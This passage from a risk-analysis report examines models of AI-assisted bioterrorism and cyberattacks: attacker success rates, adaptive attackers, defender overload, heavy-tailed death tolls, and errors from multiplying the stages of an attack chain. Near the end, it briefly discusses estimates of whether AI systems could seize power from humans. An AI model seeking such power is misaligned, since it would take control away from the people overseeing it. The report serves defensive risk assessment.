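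In Righetti's model, deterrence is part of the intent rate and interdiction is part of the operational success rate. Containment affects both the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the death toll. Lowering that 20% to 15% would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic by a quarter, with or without AI. Deterrence is harder to isolate, because people who decide against an attack rarely leave a record. An intent rate based on past cases already reflects past deterrence, so a modeller who also subtracted deterred attackers would count them twice. The surveyed experts estimated that safeguards would remove nine tenths of the added risk, but this figure covers several defences at once and can't be used to estimate the effect of any one of them.

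The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that cyberattackers commonly have to perform several actions, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect them. SaferAI's ransomware scenario has nine technical steps with a combined success rate of 6.4%. If defenders reduced the chance of success at each step by a tenth, the combined rate would fall to about 2.5%. If attackers increased it by a tenth at each step, the combined rate would more than double.

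### Evidence for the operational success rate

Righetti had no direct data on how often people trying to start an epidemic get past real-world obstacles, so he looked at other crimes. His largest source is the database of attempts to obtain CBRN weapons that he also used for the intent rate.

| Evidence | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts in the database | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| Attempts by individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% |
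| Attempts to obtain biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| Individuals seeking biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Terrorists interested in biological weapons, 20th century | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| Plots against US presidents that injured the target | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Sophisticated, high-value heists | 18 of 23 | 78% |

The 21% for individuals seeking biological agents looks the most relevant, but with only 48 cases, its 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 34%. The figure could be too high because successes are easier to observe than failures. If the database missed half of all failures, the true rate would be 10 in 86, or 12%. It could also be too low, because some attempts involved closely monitored substances, and Righetti thinks general biological equipment may be easier to get. Most of the 48 people probably wanted toxins, since the database has only 13 cases of people seeking other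 biological agents between 1993 and 2024. The figure also covers only acquiring a weapon, which is one part of the operational stage.

The remaining rows have clearer biases. Righetti treats the 57% as too high because successes are more likely to be recorded. The 6% is too low because presidents have exceptional protection. The heist study probably selected unusually capable thieves. Righetti also cites figures showing that about a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe and a tenth of those in the United States kill someone. Some of those attackers did not intend to kill, and others failed for technical reasons, so these figures probably understate operational success too.

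Many lone attackers reveal information about their plans. In three studies that Righetti cites, 21% shared some details of the planned attack, 26% revealed specific intentions, and 76% leaked information in some way. The figures differ partly because the studies defined leaking differently. Righetti assumes that attackers who leak their plans fail, and he uses the two lower figures to set an upper bound on success of about 75%. The third figure would lower that bound to 24%. But attackers who leak may still succeed, because a leak can stop an attack only if somebody hears the information, takes it seriously and reports it.

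Another study found that lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, and that 80% went more than a year without arrest. Both figures fit a constant hazard rate of about 0.2 arrests per year for each attacker not yet arrested. At that rate, the police would arrest about 5% of attackers within three months and 18% within a year. AI that shortened preparation from a year to three months would therefore cut the chance of arrest by more than two thirds, even if it gave no help with secrecy.

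This calculation is only a rough guide. The study covered people whom the police eventually arrested, so the rate for all plotters is probably lower. But nobody knows how much illegal activity these people carried out during those years, and sustained laboratory work might attract attention sooner. Terrorist groups lasted only 370 days on average, perhaps because their members have to communicate.

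Righetti estimates about 20% for novices in general, with a range from 10% to 60%, and then raises the estimate for those who have mastered the technical task. The source figures run from 6% to 78%, so the 20% is a reasonable judgement rather than a measurement. Apart from the arrest times, the sources also don't separate attackers stopped by the police from those who failed through their own mistakes, so they can inform only the combined operational success rate.

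### Attackers who respond to defences

A rate based on past cases describes how attackers fared against past defences. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of 28 biological agents, in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices of target and weapon. A National Research Council committee reviewed it in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised the department to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it.

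The committee found mathematical errors and unnecessary complexity, but its most basic objection was to how the model treated terrorists. Probabilities based on past events suit earthquakes, but terrorists observe defences and adjust their tactics. The committee argued that the analysis should calculate the probability that they would choose a particular attack instead of taking it as an input. It proposed models in which terrorists pursue their own goals, including one where the defender invests first, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with the resources already in place.

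Five of the committee's members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the method would have rated the September 11 attacks an insignificant risk, because experts would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon. This is a stronger objection to assessing one scenario at a time than to a complete model, which adds up many unlikely scenarios and can still give a large total. But a model can include only the scenarios experts think of, and attackers have a reason to look for the ones they missed.

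Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities. Analysts can estimate probabilities from current defences and what they know of terrorists' motives and abilities, then revise them when defences change. For example, one analysis judged that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter terrorists from using them. Since analysts rarely know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers the original estimate alongside the revised one.

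They also argue that leaving out numbers has its own problems. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One senior analyst meant a 65% chance, but the State Department took the phrase to mean considerably less, and the other analysts who worked on the estimate had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

Brown, a former member of the committee, and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that revising the estimates is not enough, because an attacker may act on information the defender lacks. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking chooses the third, because the defender has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two seem unlikely to work. As a result, the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

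Another of their examples doesn't require the attacker to see the defender's analysis. The attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from both plans to 200,000 each. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Defence | Attacker simply chooses B | Attacker can first learn whether B would work |
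|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Divide between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender concentrates the defences there. But if the attacker can investigate B beforehand, there is a 40% chance that he will find it would fail and switch to A, which is undefended. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives compared with no defence, while dividing the defences saves 576,000. The conventional analysis therefore leads to the worse defence and predicts only a third of the deaths that should be expected.

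Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, because they abandon plans they know would fail. In this example, an attacker who investigated neither plan would always attack and would succeed 60% of the time. If he could investigate both plans, he would attack only 72% of the time, but every attack would succeed. There would be fewer attempts but more successful attacks, so a fall in attempts is not by itself evidence that deterrence has reduced harm.

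Ezell and colleagues' approach can give a reasonable estimate of risk under a given set of defences. Brown and Cox's objection matters most when someone uses that estimate to choose between defences. Righetti keeps defences the same when he compares risk with and without AI, so the objection has limited force against that comparison. It has more force against his estimate that halving the added risk with a safeguard would save $50 billion a year, because attackers who can't use one AI system may turn to another. How much attackers adapt also depends on who they are. Many lone terrorists make basic mistakes and may never consider a second plan, but a ransomware gang that makes 200 attempts a year can keep changing its methods.

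### When attempts multiply

Suppose police stop 10 of 20 attempts a year. If AI triples the number of attempts to 60 and police still stop half, the number that get through also triples, from 10 to 30. In practice, the share stopped may fall because investigators run out of time, or rise because they learn from the extra cases.

| | Attempts | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 10 | 10 |
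| With AI, same share stopped | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| With AI, investigators overloaded | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| With AI, investigators learn to stop 80% | 60 | 48 | 12 |

So with the same increase in attempts, anywhere from 12 to 50 get through. Investigators would have to stop five out of every six attempts to keep the number at 10.

Genuine attempts at lone-actor epidemics are probably too rare to cause an overload, though false leads could still take up investigators' time. If Righetti's intent rates apply to everyone he counts, there are about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide at baseline and 5.2 in his first AI scenario. His figures also imply about 330 attempts for every release at baseline but only about 90 in the AI scenario, so the authorities would have fewer failed plots to learn from before the first release, even though AI increases the number of attempts. The National Research Council's committee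 thought that a first attack would change every assumption and parameter value in the department's model, so the same rates should not carry over to a second.

Overload is a more immediate concern in computer security. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models can write plausible but false reports of software flaws in seconds, while human experts spend hours or days checking them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that fully autonomous attacks could run continuously against many targets and overwhelm human defenders.

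A simple queue shows how suddenly an overload can develop. If flaws arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month and a team can fix μ a month, the average time from arrival to repair in the standard textbook model is

1 / (μ − λ) months

If a team can fix 110 flaws a month and receives 100, the average delay is about three days. The delay doubles to six days if the team receives 105 a month, and reaches a month at 109. Above 110, the backlog grows without limit. A model with a fixed chance of success would not capture how delays grow as more flaws arrive.

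*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) combines a queue of this sort with a changing number of attackers. While a flaw remains unpatched, the attackers targeting it multiply or die out at random. If their number tends to grow, it can grow exponentially during a long delay. The paper treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. In one scenario, defenders patch fast enough, but the number of attackers grows faster than defenders can find new flaws. This result is theoretical, and its practical relevance depends on how fast attackers actually multiply.

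### What happens when both sides invest more

AI could let both attackers and defenders do much more with the same staff. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens as investment in a conflict grows. In their simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, growth favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

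Their article for War on the Rocks explains how this works for software. At first, getting better at finding flaws mainly helps attackers discover ones that defenders have missed. Eventually, defenders find every flaw that anyone could find, and attackers have nothing left to exploit.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. If defenders patch everything they find, the expected number of flaws attackers can use is 100 × p × (1 − p). If defenders patch only half of what they find, it is 100 × p × (1 − p/2).

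| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if they patch half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

If defenders patch every flaw they find, the attackers' advantage peaks at p = 50% and then falls to zero, but if they patch only half, it never falls, however good both sides become at finding flaws. In this example, later improvements in finding flaws help defenders only if they patch more than half of what they find. The calculation also leaves out the new flaws that developers add as they write more code.

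### Is AI helping cyber defenders faster than attackers?

SaferAI's models assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, which recent evidence suggests is unrealistic. *Who Pays?* (Surnow, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that large technology companies using its Mythos model found previously unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 within a month of the model's release. These figures come from the model's developer. They count flaws found rather than fixed, so the backlog of repairs may also have grown much longer.

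There is also some evidence on how well AI can repair software flaws. In a competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The 61% could refer to all the planted flaws or only to those the system found, but either way it patched more than half of those it found. However, the flaws were artificial, and a patch doesn't protect anyone until the people running the software install it.

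*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems in 23 contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers required defenders to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, which is too strong. An experiment with 23 contests could easily miss a real advantage for either side. The result still counts against the idea that AI helps only attackers.

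Attackers have become much faster too. Surnow reports that the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its weaponization fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A defender who patched monthly could be well ahead of most attackers in 2018 but would now be weeks behind. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research in which attackers hid new flaws inside apparent bug fixes. The attacks cost about a thousandth as much as the defence, and automated defences detected only about 62% of them.

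*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites work suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, because current defensive tools find flaws but struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. It argues that defenders should use AI to attack their own systems first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain which side benefits more. Reported attacks have increased, but better detection could explain part of the rise. The report adds that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI products, while attackers can accept frequent failures.

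This uncertainty also affects how AI companies set their safety thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of Meta's thresholds covers AI that can find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Whether a model crosses this threshold therefore depends partly on how fast defenders work, so the answer could change even if the model doesn't.

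Defenders also have very unequal access to AI. Surnow writes that only about 50 critical-infrastructure organisations could use Mythos in its first two months, and about 200 after Anthropic expanded access. Smaller firms may not be able to afford such systems or the staff to run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) highlights poorly funded organisations with old computer systems, which face better-equipped attackers but cannot use AI defences.

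An average across all firms would hide this problem. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 10% succeed. If the firms that receive half of these attempts adopt AI defences that reduce the success rate against them to 2%, total successes fall from 100 to 60. If the criminals then direct every attempt at unprotected firms, the total returns to 100.

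## How much harm a successful attack would do

Yearly harm depends on how many attacks get past defences and how many people each successful attack kills. SaferAI's cyber models can start from the recorded costs of ordinary attacks. Models of epidemics started by lone actors have no comparable data, because no lone actor is known to have started one. The closest precedent is state warfare, specifically Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that these attacks caused a mean of 330 casualties each, and that one led to a regional outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths.

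Because modellers have so little evidence, they use records of terrorist attacks and natural epidemics. In both records, harm is heavy-tailed, so the average depends largely on events that have happened rarely or never.

### Power laws and the average

Statisticians often describe such records with a power law. Above some minimum size m, the chance that an event kills more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = (x / m)^(−α)

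The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier. If α is 1, an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as likely. If α is 0.5, it is about a third as likely, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2.

A power law has no upper limit, and its average is infinite when α is 1 or less. In that case, a modeller has to assume a maximum to get a finite average. The table shows how the average for epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people changes when the assumed maximum rises from 10 million deaths to 1 billion.

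| α | A tenfold deadlier epidemic is rarer by a factor of | Average deaths, maximum 10 million | Average deaths, maximum 1 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25 | 33,000 | 35,000 | 6% |
| 1 | 10 | 69,000 | 115,000 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 316,000 | 3.2 million | tenfold |

Dividing the epidemics into bands (10,000 to 100,000 deaths, 100,000 to 1 million, and so on) shows why. When α is 1, each band has a tenth as many epidemics as the one below it but ten times the deaths per epidemic, so every band adds the same amount to the average. Raising the maximum to 1 billion increases the number of bands from three to five, so the average rises by about two thirds. When α is 0.5, each band adds about three times as much as the one below, so the highest band accounts for most of the average. The average is then exactly √(m × M), where M is the assumed maximum, so a hundredfold increase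 in M raises it tenfold.

A modeller who is confident that α is well above 1 can almost ignore the maximum. But if α is 0.5, the answer depends mostly on the maximum, and the historical record gives little help in choosing it.

### The record of terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used data on 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to examine whether the September 11 attacks were a statistical outlier. In their data, the attack on New York killed 2,749 people, more than five times as many as the next deadliest attack.

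For attacks that killed at least ten people, they found an α of about 1.4. Their paper reports 2.4 because it uses the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher than the exponent in the formula above. Using 2.4 in that formula would make an attack on the scale of September 11 look 275 times rarer than it should.

A simple version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. Each had a chance of (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 0.04%, of killing 2,749 or more. Over 994 attacks, this gives an expected 0.38 events of that size and a 32% chance of at least one.

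Their full method removes the New York attack from the data, draws 10,000 random resamples of the remaining records and fits a curve to each. The power law gave a 30% chance of an attack that large, or 35% when they also re-estimated the size at which the power law begins. The stretched exponential gave 19% and the log-normal 11%. The data could not show which curve was right. All three imply that an attack the size of September 11 was not exceptionally unlikely, but their estimates differ about threefold at a size just beyond the rest of the data. The gap widens for larger events, because the two alternatives eventually fall faster than any power law.

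The number of attacks matters as much as the choice of curve. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19–46% chance of another attack on this scale if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, but only 4–12% if there were 400. For chemical and biological attacks, they estimated a 2.3% chance of one this large over the whole historical period, with a 90% interval from 0% to 8.5%. The severity distribution for these attacks had a heavier tail than most, but there were very few of them.

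*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) questions the use of large-scale historical trends alone to predict rare events. Clauset and Woodard answered in their *Rejoinder* (2014) that the worldwide distribution of attack sizes is surprisingly regular, given how much each attack depends on chance and local circumstances. They took this as a sign that the frequency of smaller attacks can help predict how often very large ones occur. The argument is reasonable for conventional terrorism, where the extrapolation runs from about 500 deaths to 2,749, but much weaker for epidemics that kill millions.

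### The record of natural epidemics

Righetti compares several estimates of an epidemic's death toll. Marani and colleagues (2021) studied epidemics since 1600 and found that their severity follows a Pareto (power-law) distribution. Righetti takes their average to be 2.2 million deaths per year of an epidemic. Glennerster and colleagues (2023) lowered that average to 1.5 million through adjustments that included using only modern data and removing a tail that reached 1 billion deaths. These figures seem to be annual, so Righetti doubles them, assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. Fan and colleagues (2016) looked only at twentieth-century influenza pandemics and estimated about 20 million deaths per event.

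Most of the averages in Righetti's comparison, excluding Fan and colleagues, are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he also excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from epidemics larger than almost any on record. Elsewhere in the report, he cites Marani and colleagues for an average of only 300,000 deaths and doesn't explain the difference. A different cut-off could explain it, since different cut-offs make the averages in the table above differ by a factor of ten.

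His own figure, an average of 2.5 million with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, falls among the averages that include extreme events, although his model hardly contains such events. In a log-normal distribution with that range, epidemics above 100 million deaths contribute only about 3% of the average. The model also contains few small epidemics. Only 5% kill fewer than 100,000 people, compared with 68% (α = 0.5) or 90% (α = 1) under a power law starting at 10,000 deaths. These two differences shift the average in opposite directions, so 2.5 million may be a fair average even though the shape of the distribution differs from the historical one.

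At the model's baseline chance of 0.16% a year, an average of 0.4 million deaths per epidemic would mean 640 expected deaths a year, and an average of 4.5 million would mean 7,200. That elevenfold difference comes only from how researchers treat the historical record.

### Extrapolating to billions of deaths

Millett and Snyder-Beattie went much further along the curve to estimate the risk of human extinction. They took an α of about 0.5 for chemical and biological terrorism from earlier research and assumed one attack a year. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then

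(5,000,000,000)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

They assumed that one in ten such attacks would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, they used an α of 0.41 and assumed one new war every two years. They attributed a tenth of the wars that kill more than 5 billion people to biological weapons, and again assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million.

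The article calls its method a "naive power law extrapolation", and its terrorism estimate fits poorly even with the article's own data. The assumed rate of one attack a year matches a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. If α were 0.5, about four of those attacks should have killed more than 100 people, and the probability that none would is about 1%. Only one of the 42 killed anybody, and it killed five people.

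The likely reason is that the count of attacks includes hoaxes and threats, while the exponent seems to describe only attacks that hurt somebody. The exponent may cover injuries as well as deaths, since the paper's example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is Aum Shinrikyo's, which most victims survived. If only one attack in 42 causes any deaths, the estimated extinction risk falls from 1.4 in a million to about 1 in 30 million.

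Clauset and Woodard's results support the same conclusion. With one attack a year and an α of 0.5, the chance of at least one chemical or biological attack killing 2,749 people within 40 years would be more than 50%, compared with their estimate of 2.3%.

The formula also doesn't cap deaths at the size of the human population. About four fifths of the attacks it places above 5 billion deaths would kill more than 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. A cap would remove these impossible outcomes, but modelers would have to decide whether to count them as slightly smaller catastrophes or exclude them from the calculation.

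Millett and Snyder-Beattie recognise that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude and use them only for rough comparisons. The estimates from their other two methods differ widely. Respondents to an informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 5,000 per year. A calculation based on accidents and misuse in virus research put the chance between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million per year.

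They argue that uncertainty is not reassuring, because doubt about a tiny estimated probability usually implies a higher risk. That is often true when averaging over several possible models, but it doesn't justify trusting a particular curve that fits the available data poorly.

### Whether AI-assisted attacks would follow the same pattern

One argument for using historical curves is that there have been too few large biological attacks to fit anything else. The curves have also been fairly stable. Clauset and Woodard report that the power-law pattern in terrorism persisted for 40 years, through large political changes, and held for different types of weapon. Extrapolating also avoids treating the worst event so far as the worst possible. Clauset and Woodard point to financial models with thinner tails, which gave a negligible probability to events such as widespread defaults on subprime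 mortgages.

But a bomb kills people near it, while an infection can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped, so we can learn little about the sizes of deliberate epidemics from the sizes of bombings. Clauset and Woodard also assume that the processes behind attacks stay roughly the same over time, which would no longer hold if AI brought in new attackers or made new methods possible. They urge strong caution about using their estimates for particular weapons to predict the future.

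Natural epidemics are a better match for contagion, but no attacker chose the pathogens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that evolution may work against diseases that are both extremely deadly and extremely widespread, and that a disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome medical countermeasures to threaten everyone. They fear that deliberate design could escape the evolutionary limit. If so, the natural record understates the worst cases. According to Righetti, however, respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than Marani and colleagues' data imply, perhaps because such an attack would be very hard to design. Righetti had shown them the historical evidence, so he treats their answers as a check on it rather than as independent support.

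An attacker's choices could also raise or lower the average harm. Someone with limited skill may settle for the easiest option, but someone who wants mass death will avoid options likely to cause only a small outbreak. Righetti's model gives biologists with doctorates and science graduates the same death toll, but one reviewer expected the biologists to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm. Such a gap would reduce the estimated effect of AI, which mainly adds attackers without specialist training. If an epidemic started by a biologist killed 100 times as many people as one started by anyone else, Righetti's first AI scenario would roughly double expected deaths instead of raising them sevenfold.

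These objections mean that a close fit to old data can't establish whether the historical tail is too heavy or too light. The objections don't establish this either, so a modeller should show results for several maximum death tolls and several values of α.

### "Expected deaths" that are really medians

Righetti's figure of 2,000 "expected deaths" a year at baseline looked like a median when compared with his point values, and his 90% interval of 146 to 35,000 supports that reading. The interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(146 × 35,000), or about 2,300, which is close to 2,000. He also puts the median at about 2,000 deaths when describing a graph of the results.

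If the results follow a log-normal distribution, the formula from the first section gives the mean. The interval implies

σ = ln(35,000 / 146) / (2 × 1.645) = 1.67

which makes the mean 4.0 times the median. The same calculation works for his AI scenarios.

| Deaths per year | Baseline | AI Lab and Ops Coach | With Virus Discovery added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as "expected" | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
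| Midpoint of the interval | 2,300 | 19,000 | 63,000 |
| Mean of a log-normal with that interval | 9,000 | 79,000 | 255,000 |

The reported 14,000 is somewhat below the midpoint of its interval, so a log-normal is only an approximation. Centring the curve on 14,000 instead would give a mean of about 58,000.

Fitting a log-normal to his interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic, 0.02% to 1.4%, gives a similar baseline. The distribution's mean is 0.38%, and multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths gives about 9,600 deaths a year. Treating his ranges for the individual parameters as independent log-normals gives roughly 15,000. The point values gave only 4,000 because they combine a mean death toll with values closer to the median for several other factors, especially the intent rate.

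In an appendix of instructions to the model's reviewers, Righetti warns that most of the expected damage may come from the tail. His example is a log-normal from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, which has a mean of 2.7 million, or 1.7 million if it is cut off at 10 million. He compares this with an invented distribution that has a 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, a 40% chance of 100,000 and a 10% chance of 10 million. He gives its average as 1.4 million, with two thirds from the worst case. The correct average is 1.05 million, with 96% from the worst case, so the tail matters even more than he says. His average would be right if the middle outcome were 1 million deaths, which suggests a typing error.

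Cost-benefit decisions depend on the mean, and using means instead of medians raises the deaths AI adds in the first scenario from 12,000 a year to about 50,000–70,000. At Righetti's $8.75 million per death, preventing them would be worth about $430 billion to $610 billion a year, compared with his $100 billion. A safeguard that removed half of the added risk would be worth more than $200 billion a year instead of about $50 billion. If the value placed on lives counts as economic damage, the scenario would also reach the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

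The modeler also has to choose a value per death. In an appendix, Righetti compares sources and marks $3 million as the preferred value. Using that value would cut these sums by about two thirds. Righetti also estimates there that lost economic output adds about $0.57 million per death, so including it would raise the headline valuation by only 7%.

The mean is harder to estimate than the median. The six specialists who reviewed Righetti's model gave a median central estimate of 5,000 deaths a year at baseline, with a 90% interval from 58 to 237,000. A log-normal distribution with that interval has a mean of about 90,000, ten times the mean implied by Righetti's interval, although the central estimates differ by a factor of only 2.5. An expert who widens a range out of caution can therefore greatly raise the estimated benefit of a safeguard without learning anything new about the threat.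 Someone using the mean to justify spending should check how much the mean falls when the most extreme outcomes are removed.

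## When the stages depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional, meaning that it applies to attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Rates for attackers in general can be used only if the stages are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. The stages of real attacks are rarely independent, because success at several of them has a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, money or patience.

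Suppose an attack has five stages and half of all attackers could pass each one. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Now suppose that half of the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. The average across all attackers is still 50% at every stage, but the chance of passing all five is

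0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 29.5%

The pass rate rises after the first stage in this example because that stage removes most of the unskilled attackers, not because passing one stage makes the next easier. Of the people who reach the second stage, nine out of ten are skilled and 82% pass. The conditional rates for the five stages are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and multiplying them does give 29.5%. A modeller who used 50% five times would be applying the rate for all attackers to later stages, which few unskilled attackers reach.

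The error grows with the number of stages and with how much attackers differ. In every row below, the average attacker has a 50% chance at each stage.

| Chance per stage for each half of the attackers | Pass all 5 stages | Pass all 20 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 3.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 60% and 40% | 4.4% | 1 in 55,000 |
| 70% and 30% | 8.5% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 90% and 10% | 29.5% | 1 in 16 |

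Dependence can also lower the overall chance of success. If hasty attackers pass the first of two stages 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and cautious attackers do the reverse, then half of an evenly mixed group would pass each stage on average. If the stages were independent, 25% of the group would pass both, but only 9% do.

### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Two estimates of the risk that terrorists will explode a nuclear bomb show how much the structure of a chain can matter. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), an illustrative model by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, put the chance at about 29% per decade. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2009), listed twenty barriers a terrorist group would have to overcome. Assuming a 50% chance of overcoming each one, he put the group's chance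 of success at about one in a million.

The arithmetic behind both figures is correct. A 29% chance per decade is about 3.4% a year, and 0.5^20 is 1 in 1,048,576. But Mueller's figure is the chance that one effort succeeds, while Bunn's is the chance that any effort by any group succeeds within ten years. That difference explains only a small part of the gap, since terrorists would have to make about 36,000 efforts a year at Mueller's odds to produce Bunn's yearly rate.

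Most of the remaining gap comes from how finely each author divided the task. Bunn used a few broad stages, such as obtaining nuclear material, making a bomb and delivering it, and he allowed for several ways of obtaining the material. A short chain easily gives a result like his. For example, using invented inputs rather than Bunn's, one effort every two years with three stages at 40% each gives a 3.2% chance of success per year, or about 28% per decade. To get the same result from twenty stages, each stage would need a probability of 87%, and few people would give such a high figure for something they had described as a barrier.

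Success at Mueller's barriers also depends on some of the same factors. A group that can recruit competent scientists and keep them loyal is likely to do better than average at many of the later steps. The table above shows that even a modest difference between groups, 60% against 40%, would make success about 19 times as likely as the one-in-a-million estimate.

Bunn's and Mueller's models are less alike than Righetti suggests in citing them as experts who reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. Mueller's model has the weaker structure because it uses the same even odds twenty times. That doesn't make Bunn's 29% correct, since he chose his inputs to illustrate a method. The absence of an attack in the twenty years since he published is also weak evidence, because a risk of 29% per decade would still leave a 50% chance of no attack over that period.

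### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a tiny one. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore at most about a 2% chance overall.

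By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance of nomination at 75%. Arbital accepts that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver more likely misjudged what he would believe about the last two stages after watching Trump win the first four. He knew about conditional probability, but it is hard to revise your beliefs enough in response to a success you are only imagining.

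People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so adding stages almost automatically lowers the overall probability, which gives sceptics a motive to add more. Finally, some stages may be optional. Trump won enough delegates at the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a contested convention.

Nate Soares raises the same problem in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review of Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems could seize power from humans. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of three premises to reach about 5%. Soares's own probabilities were 85%, 95% and 95%, which give 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because his quick estimates didn't fully correct for the fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true. Most of the difference between 5% and 77% comes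 from real disagreement about AI, as Soares says, so correcting for the fallacy wouldn't show which of them is right.

In the cyber models, small errors at each stage can compound enough to change the overall result substantially. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, raising the probability of each of the nine technical steps by about 5% of its value (from 60% to 63%, for example) would raise their product from 6.4% to the 10% that the team assumed elsewhere. SaferAI's Bayesian networks use conditional probabilities, but an expert who considers one step at a time may still picture a typical gang instead of the more capable gangs that have reached that step.

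### How a chain can overstate risk

Yudkowsky concluded that people should not use this style of reasoning at all. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects a general ban in a passage quoted in the critique *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accepts that enough stages, combined with false modesty about each one, can make almost anything look improbable. But he says people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting that several things must all go right. Five stages with a 90% probability each give a combined probability of 59%, and five at 80% give 33%.

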